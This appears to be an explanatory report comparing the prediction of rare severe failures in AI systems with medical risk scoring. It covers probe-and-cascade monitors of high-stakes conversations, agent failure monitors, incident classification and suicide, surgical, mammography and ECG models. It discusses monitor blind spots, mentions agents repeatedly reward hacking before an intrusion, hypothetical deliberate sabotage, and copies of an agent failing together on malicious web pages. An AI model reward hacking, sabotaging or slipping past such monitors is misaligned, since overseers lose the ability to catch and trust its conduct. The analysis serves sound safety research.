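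The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, about as good as medium-sized language models that need roughly a million times more compute. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. Most of the probe's flags were correct because half of the test cases were high-stakes. If only one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, about 4% of its flags would be correct.

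The cascade sends conversations with middling probe scores to a language model and averages the two scores. If it sends 40% of conversations, for instance, the 30% with the lowest probe scores get no second check. This saves money, but a high-stakes conversation with a very low probe score stays in the low-risk group.

Combining the probe with a language model helped, even with some language models that were less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. With the strongest language model, the cascade performed about as well as that model alone while using a fraction of the compute.

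The cascade's AUROC doesn't show how many high-stakes conversations got the lowest scores. Researchers could easily count them in a test where every case has a label. In live traffic, they would have to label a large random sample of the conversations that the probe scored as safe.

Sending on conversations with middle scores also makes more sense in a balanced test than in real use. The probe is least certain about these conversations when half of all cases are high-stakes. If only one in 1,000 is high-stakes, nearly all the conversations with middle scores are harmless, so a company would have to send on a higher band of scores or accept many wasted checks.

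A conversation can be high-stakes without the model failing, as when it gives excellent advice about chest pain. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and McKenzie and colleagues removed the cases it rated ambiguous. People who labelled samples of the data mostly agreed with GPT-4o, but the removed cases might well be the hardest ones in real use. Single words or phrases could also mislead the probes. One probe classed a harmless question about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because it mentioned an "emergency exit", and phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the scores of serious cases.

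Adding 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would operate noticeably raised its accuracy, and with more it outperformed the best language model that had only been given instructions. Half of those conversations were high-stakes, a mix that would be hard to collect if the cases of interest were rare.

### Which run will fail?

Other classifiers monitor an agent as it works and predict whether the current run will fail. Their published AUROCs are often high, between 0.85 and 0.94. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) suspected that these classifiers had mostly learned to recognise difficult tasks.

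They give an example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A classifier that uses only the task to score each attempt, and rates the second task as riskier, has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. But it can't distinguish failed attempts from successful ones within either task.

The researchers then compared successful and failed attempts by the same model at the same task. Early in a run, existing monitors had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.55, barely better than guessing. The monitors improved later in the run and did better with weaker agents. Stopping runs early saved compute only when the AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. That threshold is for saving compute, so a developer worried about a severe failure might reasonably act on a weaker signal.

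*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with 3,492 coding runs by seven more recent models. (Assunção worked on both studies.) Classifiers given the record of each run after it had reached 20 steps had an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how often other models failed the same task reached 0.92. Once the researchers accounted for task difficulty and model ability, the record of the run added nothing measurable. Most of the classifiers were simple, so a more capable one might detect more.

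Both studies are about ordinary failures, such as code that doesn't fix a bug. If severe failures follow the same pattern, a monitor could get a high AUROC by learning that cybersecurity tasks are more dangerous than spreadsheet tasks. That would help a developer decide where to put safeguards, but not which cybersecurity run to stop.

### Whole systems

No published study appears to have trained a classifier on AI systems with low risk ratings to predict which would later do severe harm. Uesato and colleagues came closest when they compared 50 humanoid agents. They ranked whole agents by estimating each one's failure rate in a simulator, but they didn't use records of what had happened to earlier agents after release.

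There are too few rated systems to learn from. If 1% of systems rated low-risk later failed severely, researchers would have to follow about 10,000 of them to observe the 100 failures that statisticians often want for a test. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models, but few have a risk rating that researchers could compare with later events. Developers also update their systems after release, so the version that fails may not be the one they rated.

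Outcomes are hard to establish too. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, mostly from the press, and people can't easily grade the severity of every incident by hand. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses the language model Claude Sonnet to do this. The model first summarises the reports and sorts the incident into categories from MIT's AI Risk Repository. Then, in a separate step, it rates the severity of the harm in ten areas, such as physical injury, financial loss and privacy. The second step uses only the structured facts, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to errors. The results appear on a public website, the AI Incident Tracker.

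Mylius's spot-checks suggest that the tool's severity rating differs from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, and by more in a few. He describes the trends in the data as illustrative until further checks are done. Even a low error rate matters when severe incidents are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 incidents are truly severe, and the tool wrongly rates 2% of the other 980 above the cut-off. About half of the incidents labelled severe would then be mislabelled, and a classifier would be trained on those wrong labels.

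Better labels would not be enough, because the database contains only systems that someone has linked to an incident. A classifier would also need examples of low-rated systems that caused no harm to learn how the two groups differ. Mylius's tool assigns each incident a risk level under the EU's AI Act, but these levels can't substitute for a developer's pre-release rating because they are based on reports written after the harm occurred.

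### Are the failures random?

A classifier can predict a failure only if something distinguishes it beforehand. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, present evidence that models' errors become less consistent on harder tasks. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, so a model that always chooses the same wrong option has only bias. Variance is the scatter of a model's answers around their average, and it is high when the model keeps changing its answer. The researchers use *incoherence* to mean the share of total error that comes from variance.

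Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Even in repeated attempts at the same question, longer attempts were less consistent but about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, although that last trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

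They caution that their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training had rewarded roughly the right things. They expect bias to dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. The reward hacking before the Hugging Face intrusion may be an example, since the agents cheated repeatedly and in similar ways.

Incoherence is also a poor measure for rare failures. Suppose a model fails at a task with probability p and otherwise succeeds. With squared error, the total error is p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so incoherence, which is variance divided by total error, is 1 − p. A failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts is therefore 99.9% incoherent even if it is the same deliberate sabotage every time, so high incoherence can't show whether a rare failure was an accident.

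It also can't show whether a classifier could have predicted the failure, as two invented systems illustrate.

| System | Overall failure rate | Incoherence | Failures caught by flagging the best 1% of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every query fails once in 10,000 tries | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 1% |
| 1% of queries fail once in 100 tries, the rest never | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 100% |

If every query carries the same risk, no classifier that sees only the query can predict failures better than chance, though an evaluator can still estimate the failure rate by sampling. If the risk is concentrated in a few queries, a classifier can find all of them, but 99 out of 100 flagged queries will not lead to a failure.

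Real systems seem to fall between these extremes. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* argues that failures are "systematic, not random", because most come from a few inputs. But it counts a failure only when the most common of several answers is wrong, which removes many random errors before the analysis. The rewording experiment by Angell and colleagues also suggests that the input can matter a lot.

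In a pilot study by Shi and Assunção, two older Llama models each attempted 522 coding tasks at least four times. Task difficulty explained 53% of the variation in success, and differences between runs of the same model on the same task explained 42%. If severe failures followed the same pattern, a classifier that saw only the task could predict a useful part of the risk, but much of the risk would remain unpredictable. The study measured only whether the code worked, so it doesn't show whether severe failures follow this pattern.

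Developers can reduce random errors without predicting them. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. Averaging works for questions, but not for an agent that has already deleted a database and can't undo the deletion. A classifier that checks each action before it runs might still stop the deletion, because it can examine the action itself instead of predicting the failure from the task alone.

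## What happened when medicine searched for rare deaths among low-risk patients?

Hospital records link the risk scores of large numbers of patients to their later outcomes. Researchers have used these records to study rare deaths among low-risk patients, especially in psychiatry and surgery.

In 1985 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk.

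| Group | Patients | Risk of death | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 5,000 | 5% | 250 |
| Low-risk | 95,000 | 0.5% | 475 |

A high-risk patient is ten times as likely to die as a low-risk one, but there are 19 times as many low-risk patients, so about two-thirds of the deaths occur among them. The low-risk group has more deaths whenever the ratio of the groups' sizes is larger than the ratio of their risks.

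This can happen even if the score is perfectly calibrated. Rose concluded that prevention should often aim at the whole population. In the example, halving the risk of every low-risk patient would prevent about 237 deaths, almost as many as would occur in the entire high-risk group.

### Forty years of suicide prediction

Psychiatrists have long tried to identify the patients most likely to die by suicide. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 studies that divided patients into higher- and lower-risk groups and recorded later suicides. The studies covered 315,309 people, of whom 3,114 died by suicide.

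Over about five years, 5.5% of high-risk patients and 0.9% of lower-risk patients died by suicide. The ratings were therefore informative, but about 95% of high-risk patients did not die this way. The pooled sensitivity was 56%, so the other 44% of suicides were among lower-risk patients.

The studies appeared between 1970 and 2015, and Large and colleagues found no improvement over that time. The odds of suicide were 4.9 times as high for high-risk patients as for the rest in studies from before 2000, and 4.6 times as high in later studies. Scores that combined more risk factors did no better than those that used fewer.

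The odds ratios in the individual studies behind these averages varied widely, from about 1 to 37. Studies with weak results also seemed less likely to be published. When Large and colleagues adjusted for this, their overall estimate fell from 4.8 to 3.2.

By contrast, treatment may have made the ratings look less accurate than they were, if doctors watched high-risk patients more closely and prevented some suicides. Large and colleagues could not estimate how often this happened.

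*Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) examined a wider range of methods, from doctors' judgement to machine learning. It included 86 papers, which described 102 models and covered more than 20 million people. The pooled sensitivity was 44%, so more than half of the suicides occurred among people whom the models had not placed in the highest-risk group. In the 36 cohort studies that allowed the calculation, only 2.8% of the people placed in the highest-risk group died by suicide.

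Even these results are probably optimistic, because researchers fitted each model to the same deaths they used to measure its accuracy. They considered more than 12,000 possible risk factors. At the usual 5% significance level, over 600 could appear significant by chance even if none mattered, and the finished models contained about 777. These included both employment and unemployment, and both being married and being unmarried.

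Machine-learning models had an odds ratio of 11.6, compared with 4.7 for doctors' judgement, but the differences between types of model were not statistically significant. The machine-learning models used about four times as many risk factors as the other statistical models. Among the other models, those with only two or three factors did as well as more elaborate ones.

Corke and colleagues think machine learning might still improve, for example by recognising that a factor raises risk in some circumstances and lowers it in others. They also consider the less hopeful possibility that most of the uncertainty about suicide comes from chance and that no amount of data would remove it.

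### Machine learning on health records

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 machine-learning studies, with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. It rated only three studies at low risk of bias and 26 at high risk. The risk for the other 24 was unclear.

The design of a study made a large difference to how accurate its model appeared.

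| Outcome and design | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort studies | 0.69 | 45% | 95% |
| Self-harm, cohort studies | 0.80 | 46% | 95% |
| Self-harm, case-control studies | 0.93 | 82% | 91% |

A case-control study compares people known to have harmed themselves with a chosen group who have not. The two groups are often the same size, and they may differ more clearly than the patients a hospital has to tell apart. Spittal and colleagues note that this design tends to overstate accuracy. In the cohort studies, which are closer to real use, the models rated more than half of the later cases low risk.

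That share depends partly on where researchers set the threshold. If a study reported results for several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flagged the top 5% of patients. A model from Quebec with a much higher threshold reached a likelihood ratio of about 100 but identified only 8% of the suicides.

The models' low-risk ratings provided little reassurance. For suicide, the review's negative predictive value was 99%, meaning 99% of patients rated low risk did not die by suicide. But at the base rate the review used, 0.7%, more than 99% of all patients would not die by suicide, whatever their rating. A low rating multiplied the estimated odds of suicide by about 0.6, which would lower a patient's estimated risk from 0.7% to about 0.4%.

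Spittal and colleagues conclude that machine learning does no better than older risk scales, but they compared their results with earlier reviews rather than testing both methods on the same patients. Some of the numbers look more favourable to machine learning. In the review by Large and colleagues, a high-risk rating had a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 (56% divided by 21%), while the newer suicide models reached 9.9.

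However, 24 of the 53 newer studies covered the general population or general hospital patients. Corke and colleagues found that models work better in these groups than among people who have attempted suicide or harmed themselves, because a past attempt is the most common risk factor and can't distinguish between people who have all made one. The higher ratio may therefore reflect an easier task. Researchers would have to run an old scale and a new model on the same patients to find out.

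### Is it worth treating the top few per cent?

Ronald Kessler and colleagues, who built suicide prediction models for American soldiers and veterans, are among the researchers who want to use such models to decide who gets intensive care. Hospitals can't admit every patient or assign each one a case manager, so it makes sense to prioritize those at highest risk. In one American study that Spittal and colleagues describe, the 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days, almost ten times the average rate.

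An early model by Kessler's team, for soldiers leaving psychiatric hospital, had an odds ratio of 22, which Large and colleagues singled out as a sign that better methods might be possible. But the team had chosen the model's 20 variables from 421 using data on only 68 suicides. A later model for veterans flagged about the top 5% by predicted risk, and that group included 22% of the suicides.

A model can miss most cases and still save money or lives. One simulation found that, at 95% specificity, a programme of contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the model caught at least 17% of cases. For cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment, the model had to catch at least 36%. The average model in the 2025 review exceeded both thresholds.

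Spittal and colleagues reply that, with a high threshold, most patients who receive intensive care would not have died or harmed themselves, while most of those who later do so receive nothing extra. They add that several treatments, including safety planning and cognitive behavioural therapy, help people who have harmed themselves without anyone first sorting them by risk. Their recommendation applies Rose's approach within a hospital: every patient who comes in after self-harm should have an assessment of their needs, treatment for the risks that can be changed, and effective aftercare.

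Targeting seems well justified when a treatment is too scarce or burdensome to offer everyone, because giving it to the 5% of patients rated at highest risk reaches far more of the people in danger than giving it out at random. The case for giving other patients less care is much weaker, because patients outside the top 5% in the American study still had about 55% of the average patient's risk.

Some developers suggest a second step, where clinicians examine the patients the model flagged. This can remove false alarms but can't catch patients the model missed, because nobody examines them again.

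### Deaths after low-risk heart surgery

Surgeons can study low-risk deaths in more detail, because the deaths usually happen within days and leave a full medical record. *Mortality in low- and very low-risk patients undergoing cardiac surgery* (Borracci, Rubio and colleagues, 2015) followed 990 patients in Buenos Aires. The researchers used EuroSCORE II, a standard score that uses 18 facts about the patient and the procedure to predict the chance of dying in hospital after a heart operation. It gave 626 patients a risk of 2% or less, which the researchers called low.

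Eleven of these patients (1.8%) died in hospital, compared with a predicted 1.04%. The observed rate was 1.73 times the predicted rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.68 to 4.43, so the score may have been right or may have understated the risk by a factor of four. Even a hospital with hundreds of low-risk patients can't easily tell whether excess deaths are due to chance or an underestimated risk.

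The score still gave some indication of which low-risk patients would die. Its AUROC in this group was 0.765, but there were so few deaths that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.91. Eight of the eleven deaths occurred among the 304 patients with a predicted risk between 1% and 2%. Lowering the cut-off from 2% to 1% would have removed those eight patients from the low-risk group, along with 296 who survived their stay.

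Two surgeons and two cardiologists then reviewed all 13 deaths within 30 days, including those after discharge. They judged seven (54%) preventable. Four involved technical errors, such as a faulty bypass graft and a pacemaker fitted too late. The other three involved failures in the system of care, such as excessive blood transfusion.

Borracci and colleagues admit that judging whether a death was preventable is subjective. They listed sudden death after discharge as a typical unpreventable cause, but the reviewers classed the one such death as preventable because of a possible problem with blood-thinning drugs. Reclassifying it would lower the preventable share of the 13 deaths to 46%.

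The review is still useful because most of the mistakes it identified happened during or after the operation. A model based only on what doctors knew beforehand could not have detected a faulty graft. Better surgery or monitoring might have saved some of these patients, even though nobody could have predicted which ones would need it.

### Better models, same information

If EuroSCORE II misses useful patterns, a more flexible model might find them. Sinha, Dong and colleagues tested this in *Comparison of machine learning techniques in prediction of mortality following cardiac surgery* (2023), using British records of 227,087 adults, of whom 6,258 (2.76%) died. They trained several models on operations from 2012 to 2016, using the same 18 variables as EuroSCORE II, and tested them on operations from 2017 to early 2019.

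| Model | AUROC in later patients |
|---|---|
| EuroSCORE II | 0.818 |
| Logistic regression, retrained on British data | 0.822 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.834 |

The best model gained only 0.016, and about a quarter of that came from retraining the traditional method on newer, local data. If doctors acted on risks of 25% or more, using XGBoost instead of EuroSCORE II would be equivalent to avoiding about 24 false alarms per 10,000 patients. Sinha and colleagues call the current clinical effect modest and suggest adding more risk factors. This fits the argument in section 6 that a new model can improve only slightly on a reasonably good score if it uses the same inputs.

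EuroSCORE II overestimated risk for British patients at every risk level, but may have underestimated it in Buenos Aires. Calibration also varied markedly between British hospitals, and changing the model made little difference to calibration within a hospital. The actual risk for a patient with a predicted risk of 2% may therefore depend on where the operation takes place.

### How an AUROC of 0.95 can come with mostly false alarms

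In *Enabling personalized perioperative risk prediction by using a machine-learning model*, Graeßner, Jungwirth and colleagues (2023) used far more information to predict deaths in hospital after planned operations other than heart surgery. Their model used 201 variables from records of 66,846 operations in Munich, including age, blood tests and how much blood the staff had ordered in advance. About 0.5% of patients died.

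The model had a high AUROC of 0.954, but its area under the *precision-recall curve* was only 0.109, where 1 is perfect. This curve shows precision (positive predictive value) at each level of recall (sensitivity) as the user lowers the threshold. The area under it is roughly the average precision, so about 11% of flagged patients die, averaged across all levels of recall.

Both numbers can be correct because they come from different comparisons. The researchers tested the model on 7,840 hospital stays. If 0.5% of these ended in death, there were about 39 deaths and 7,801 survivors. An AUROC of 0.954 means that a patient who died had, on average, a higher score than 95.4% of the survivors. The other 4.6% is about 359 survivors, nine times the number of deaths. A threshold low enough to catch a typical death will therefore usually flag many more survivors than deaths.

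Unlike the AUROC, precision depends on the base rate, so a precision-recall area has to be judged against what random guessing would produce. That area equals the base rate, here 0.005, and the Munich model's 0.109 is about 20 times that. A figure far below 1 therefore doesn't mean the model is useless, and it isn't directly comparable with one from a hospital where more patients die.

### The Pittsburgh model

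The most encouraging result comes from Mahajan, Esper and colleagues (2023), in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Identify Patients*. They used records of 1.48 million surgical patients from 20 hospitals around Pittsburgh to build a model that predicts death within 30 days from 368 variables, all available before the operation. They then tested it on 206,353 further patients who had surgery between June 2019 and May 2020.

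| | Died within 30 days | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,148 | 17,550 | 19,698 |
| Not flagged | 369 | 186,286 | 186,655 |
| Total | 2,517 | 203,836 | 206,353 |

The model flagged fewer than 10% of the patients, and they accounted for 85% of the deaths. Rose's pattern did not appear, because flagged patients were about 55 times as likely to die as the others, who outnumbered them by less than ten to one. About one in 500 unflagged patients died.

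The researchers describe this test as silent, meaning that doctors did not see the scores. That would avoid the problem in the suicide studies, where treatment may have prevented some of the deaths that a rating predicted.

About 11% of the Pittsburgh model's flags were correct, at a base rate of 1.2%. At the Munich hospital's death rate of 0.5%, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would have only about 5% of its flags correct. The two models have nearly the same AUROC (0.956 and 0.954). Much of the Pittsburgh model's apparent advantage over the Munich model may therefore come from the difference in base rates and the choice of measure.

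Deaths after surgery may be easier to predict than suicides because many of their causes, such as age, poor nutrition and heart disease, are already in the records. The Pittsburgh model also covered operations of every kind, from minor to major, so part of its high AUROC may come from identifying dangerous operations, just as some monitors of AI agents mostly identified difficult tasks. To decide how to care for patients about to have the same operation, doctors would need a separate measure of how well the model ranks those patients against each other.

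In a direct comparison on 902 patients at one hospital, the model had an AUROC of 0.945 and a widely used American risk calculator had 0.897. But the calculator was built for hospitals across the country, while the model was trained on data from the local health system. Mahajan and colleagues had not yet tested the model anywhere else. They acknowledge that their records miss some patients who go elsewhere for later care, so the true number of deaths may be higher.

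A risk score can be much less accurate in a new place. Graeßner and colleagues report that POSPOM, an older score for surgical patients, had an AUROC of 0.944 in its original study but only 0.771 in a later German test. In *Prediction of Complications and Prognostication in Perioperative Medicine*, Arina, Kaczorek and colleagues (2024) reviewed 103 machine-learning studies of surgical patients and found that only 13% had tested a model on data from outside the original source. They rated 90% of the studies at high or uncertain risk of bias.

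### Did anyone test a second model?

None of these surgical studies trained a second model on the patients whom a first score had rated low risk. Borracci and colleagues counted the deaths in that group and reviewed their causes. Sinha, Graeßner and Mahajan, each with colleagues, applied models to all the patients in their samples. The three suicide reviews measured how many cases the first rating missed, but they didn't assess a second model for the lower-risk patients either.

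A better model for all patients can also help, because it may flag some patients whom an older score rated low risk. To measure this, researchers would have to count, among only the patients the older score rated low risk, how many deaths the new model caught and how many false alarms it raised. The AUROC across all patients doesn't measure this, for the reason given in section 6.

The Pittsburgh records would be large enough to test a second model properly, because the 369 missed deaths exceed the 100 to 200 events that statisticians often want for checking a model. If the second model identified half of those deaths (about 185) and wrongly flagged 1% of the survivors (about 1,860 patients), 9% of its flags would be correct, nearly as high a share as the first model achieved among all patients.

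It is much less certain that a second model could reach that accuracy. The first model used 368 variables to separate these patients from those it flagged, so a second model with the same records could only correct the first one's mistakes. If many of the 369 patients died because of something that happened in the operating theatre, as several did in Buenos Aires, their preoperative records may contain no sign of it.

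## When has a second look at low-risk patients worked, and does it carry over to AI?

Machine-learning models have found serious disease in patients whom a first test had cleared, most clearly in breast screening and in emergency care for chest pain. In both settings, doctors could use a more accurate test to check the patients the model flagged.

### Cancers after a clear mammogram

About 30% of breast cancers in women who attend screening are *interval cancers*, which cause symptoms between a clear mammogram (a breast X-ray) and the next scheduled one. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) would find many of them earlier, but it costs too much to offer to everyone. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports on ScreenTrustMRI, a randomized trial in Stockholm that used a score from a machine-learning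 model to select women for MRI.

The score averages the results of three models' analyses of the mammogram. One estimates the woman's five-year risk of cancer, another how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and the third looks for signs of cancer that the radiologists may have overlooked. Of 59,354 women, 4,103 were eligible because they had a clear mammogram and a score in roughly the top 7%. About a third of those invited joined the trial, and the researchers assigned half of them to MRI.

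| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Had the MRI scan | 559 |
| Radiologists wanted further checks | 95 |
| Had a biopsy | 71 |
| Had cancer | 36 |

This is 64 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 16.5 per 1,000 in DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial that chose women only for their extremely dense breast tissue. Of the 59 women in Stockholm who needed further checks but had no cancer diagnosis, 35 had a biopsy that found no cancer and 24 had not finished follow-up.

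The score and the scan identified cancer much better together than either did alone. Salim and colleagues estimate from Swedish averages that about 0.7% of all screened women would be diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screening round. Among the women the score selected, the rate was 6.4%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. The MRI reading had a ratio of about 9, assuming it missed no cancers. Together they multiplied the odds of cancer by nearly 90, so 38% of the women called back had cancer.

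The trial can't show how many cancers the score missed, because women with lower scores had no MRI. Salim and colleagues estimate that the 36 cancers found by MRI equal 63% of those expected in a screened population large enough to include 559 women with high scores. That figure is probably too high, because a first round of MRI also finds tumours that would have taken longer to appear, and women who volunteer may have a higher risk than average.

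The trial mainly tests whether MRI reduces advanced cancers over 27 months. Follow-up was due to end in August 2025, but the researchers don't appear to have published the result. The evidence is better for women with very dense breasts. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that extra MRI halved their interval cancers, from about 5.0 to 2.5 per 1,000 screens, but produced about 80 false positives per 1,000.

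A model that reads only the mammogram will still miss many cancers. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers and found that a different AI model had given 19 of them (41%) a low risk score. For 12 of those 19, radiologists who knew about the later cancer found no sign of it in the earlier images.

### Blocked arteries without the standard sign

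When an artery supplying the heart is completely blocked, doctors need to reopen it quickly. To find these blockages, they check the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for a raised section called ST elevation. Many blocked arteries don't produce ST elevation.

*Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* (Lindow, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial ECG model, Queen of Hearts, on the records of 24,511 patients with chest pain at five Swedish emergency departments. The table shows the patients whose ECG did not meet the standard criteria for ST elevation.

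| | Blocked artery | No blocked artery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 143 | 188 | 331 |
| Not flagged | 217 | 23,352 | 23,569 |
| Total | 360 | 23,540 | 23,900 |

The model found 40% of the blocked arteries that the criteria had missed, and 43% of its flags were correct. It raised about two false alarms per hospital per month. Unlike the surgical studies in section 8, this study directly tested a second classifier within a low-risk group.

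The model's likelihood ratio was about 50, the same as for the invented classifier in section 6 with 99% specificity. Only 2% of that classifier's flags were correct, because just one in 2,375 of its low-risk interactions was a severe failure. Among the Swedish patients, one in 66 had a blocked artery. Most of the apparent difference in usefulness between the two classifiers therefore comes from the base rate.

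The comparison may overstate the model's advantage, because software applied the ST criteria to each patient's first ECG, and a doctor might have noticed other warning signs. The study was also retrospective, so nobody acted on the flags. Three of the nine authors hold shares in the company that makes the model, although the company ran it without knowing the diagnoses.

Queen of Hearts detected 52% of all blocked arteries in the Swedish study, whereas an earlier version detected 80.6% in its original validation, according to *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*. The Swedish researchers used a stricter threshold, but lowering it to about the original level would have raised detection only to 61%. The remaining gap probably arose because ambulances had already taken patients with obvious ECGs straight to a specialist unit, leaving the harder cases.

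Some blocked arteries may leave no usable trace on an ECG. *Machine learning for ECG diagnosis and risk stratification of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Al-Zaiti, Martin-Gill and colleagues, 2023) tested another model on 3,287 American patients, after excluding those whom ambulance crews had diagnosed from ST elevation. The model rated 28 of the 209 patients with blocked arteries low risk, and 24 of those 28 had ECGs with no diagnostic changes.

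### Using X-rays to clear patients

New information can also help identify patients who really are at low risk. During the covid-19 pandemic, hospitals wanted to know which patients they could safely send home. Mu, Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*, added chest X-rays to a score based on measurements such as age, breathing rate and oxygen level. They required a negative predictive value of 95%, meaning at most 5% of the patients rated low risk would later deteriorate. At that standard, the original score rated 1.6% of patients low risk and the combined model rated 11.1%.

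The X-ray model alone predicted worse than the score, but it still helped because it contributed different information. It hardly helped find high-risk patients, for whom the AUROC rose only from 0.800 to 0.806.

The gain for low-risk patients is less certain than it looks. The test covered 500 hospital stays at one centre, so 1.6% is eight stays, and one more deterioration among them would have changed the result. The researchers also reported results on the same patients they had used to find the thresholds.

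### Models that added little

Champetier, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis*, tested a Korean model that detects heart attacks from ECGs on 12,630 European patients. Its AUROC was 0.78 in one group and 0.84 in the other. The usual blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, scored 0.94 and 0.93. Combining the model with the blood test gave 0.95 in both groups.

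At its preset threshold, the model ruled out a heart attack in 2,143 patients, but nearly 60 of them were having one. Its sensitivity was about 97.5%, below the 99% that doctors want before they send someone home.

Trials in which doctors acted on a model's output have also had disappointing results. RAPIDx AI tested a decision aid in 12 Australian hospitals. The aid did not reduce cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks or unplanned readmissions within six months, according to the European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* (2024). According to the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024), the patients already had raised troponin, so this was not a second look at a low-risk group. But the trial shows that better advice doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes,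 because the aid improved patients' care without reducing these events.

In PROTEUS, a British trial, AI helped doctors decide which patients needed an *angiogram*, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. The American College of Cardiology's *PROTEUS and RAPIDxAI Studies Explore Use of AI in the ED* (2024) reports no significant difference in how appropriate the decisions were with and without AI.

It is still unknown whether Queen of Hearts improves survival. *Bifascicular Block Associated With Myocardial Infarction* describes DIFOCCULT-3, a randomized trial of the model in 6,000 patients in Turkey. The trial was due to report one-year results in 2026.

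### What makes a second look useful

The more successful models used information that the first test had not, though this doesn't always require new data. The Stockholm score used the same mammograms as the radiologists, but it also estimated future risk and how easily a tumour could be missed. For 16 of the 36 cancers, one of those two estimates was higher than the score for visible signs of cancer. An AI developer could similarly train a classifier to recognise both conversations that look dangerous and those in which the first filter is unreliable, such as very long ones.

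A more accurate test then has to determine which flags are correct. In Stockholm this was an MRI scan followed by a biopsy, and for a suspected blocked artery it is an angiogram. Psychiatrists have no such test for suicide risk, which is one reason their flags are much harder to act on.

Researchers also need enough events to train the model, and events can be scarce even in huge datasets. Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had 540,372 ECGs for *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization*, but only 1,583 came from patients with a blocked artery. Their model's AUROC was at least 0.95 on Swedish test data. In a Brazilian hospital, it was 0.96 for blocked arteries with ST elevation and 0.82 for those without it, the cases where a second look would matter most.

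A test with fewer events provides very little evidence. In *Multi-class subarachnoid hemorrhage severity prediction*, Khan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that works in stages to predict how patients fare after a brain haemorrhage. They report 86% accuracy within the group with poor outcomes. But the two worst categories contained only 14 and 15 of the 535 patients. Each round of testing used a fifth of the data, so it included only about three patients from each of those categories.

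Finally, the false alarms have to be tolerable. More than 90% of the MRI scans in Stockholm led to no cancer diagnosis, which was acceptable because a scan takes 12 minutes and does little harm.

### Interactions are a better match than systems

An AI developer could meet these conditions for single interactions. A second classifier can read a whole session or the model's activations, as the cascades in section 7 do. A person or a stronger model can then check each flag. A developer with millions of interactions also has some chance of collecting enough failures, especially if it can provoke more.

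The comparison with patients doesn't hold for whole systems. Too few have been rated to learn from (see section 7), and they have no equivalent of a biopsy. A deeper evaluation may find a dangerous capability, but it can't confirm in advance that the system will cause a disaster.

### When copies fail together

Heart attacks and most other medical emergencies strike patients independently, though an infection or a faulty batch of implants can harm many at once. Copies of an AI model share the same weights and often the same instructions, so whatever makes one fail may make thousands fail on the same day, just as the CrowdStrike update crashed Windows machines.

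Suppose 10,000 patients each have a 0.1% chance of a severe event in any month, independently of one another. Suppose also that a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, which fail only when a particular kind of malicious web page is circulating. Such a page circulates in one month out of 100 on average, and 10% of the copies fail that month.

| | Patients | Copies of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate per month | 0.1% | 0.1% |
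| Average number of events per month | 10 | 10 |
| Usual number in a month | 4 to 17 | 0 |
| Number in the worst month of 100 | About 18 | About 1,000 |
| Chance of a month with no events | 1 in 22,000 | 99% |

The two groups have the same average rate, but that rate describes only the patients well. A hospital can plan for about ten emergencies a month, while the company will see no failures for years and then have to deal with about 1,000 at once.

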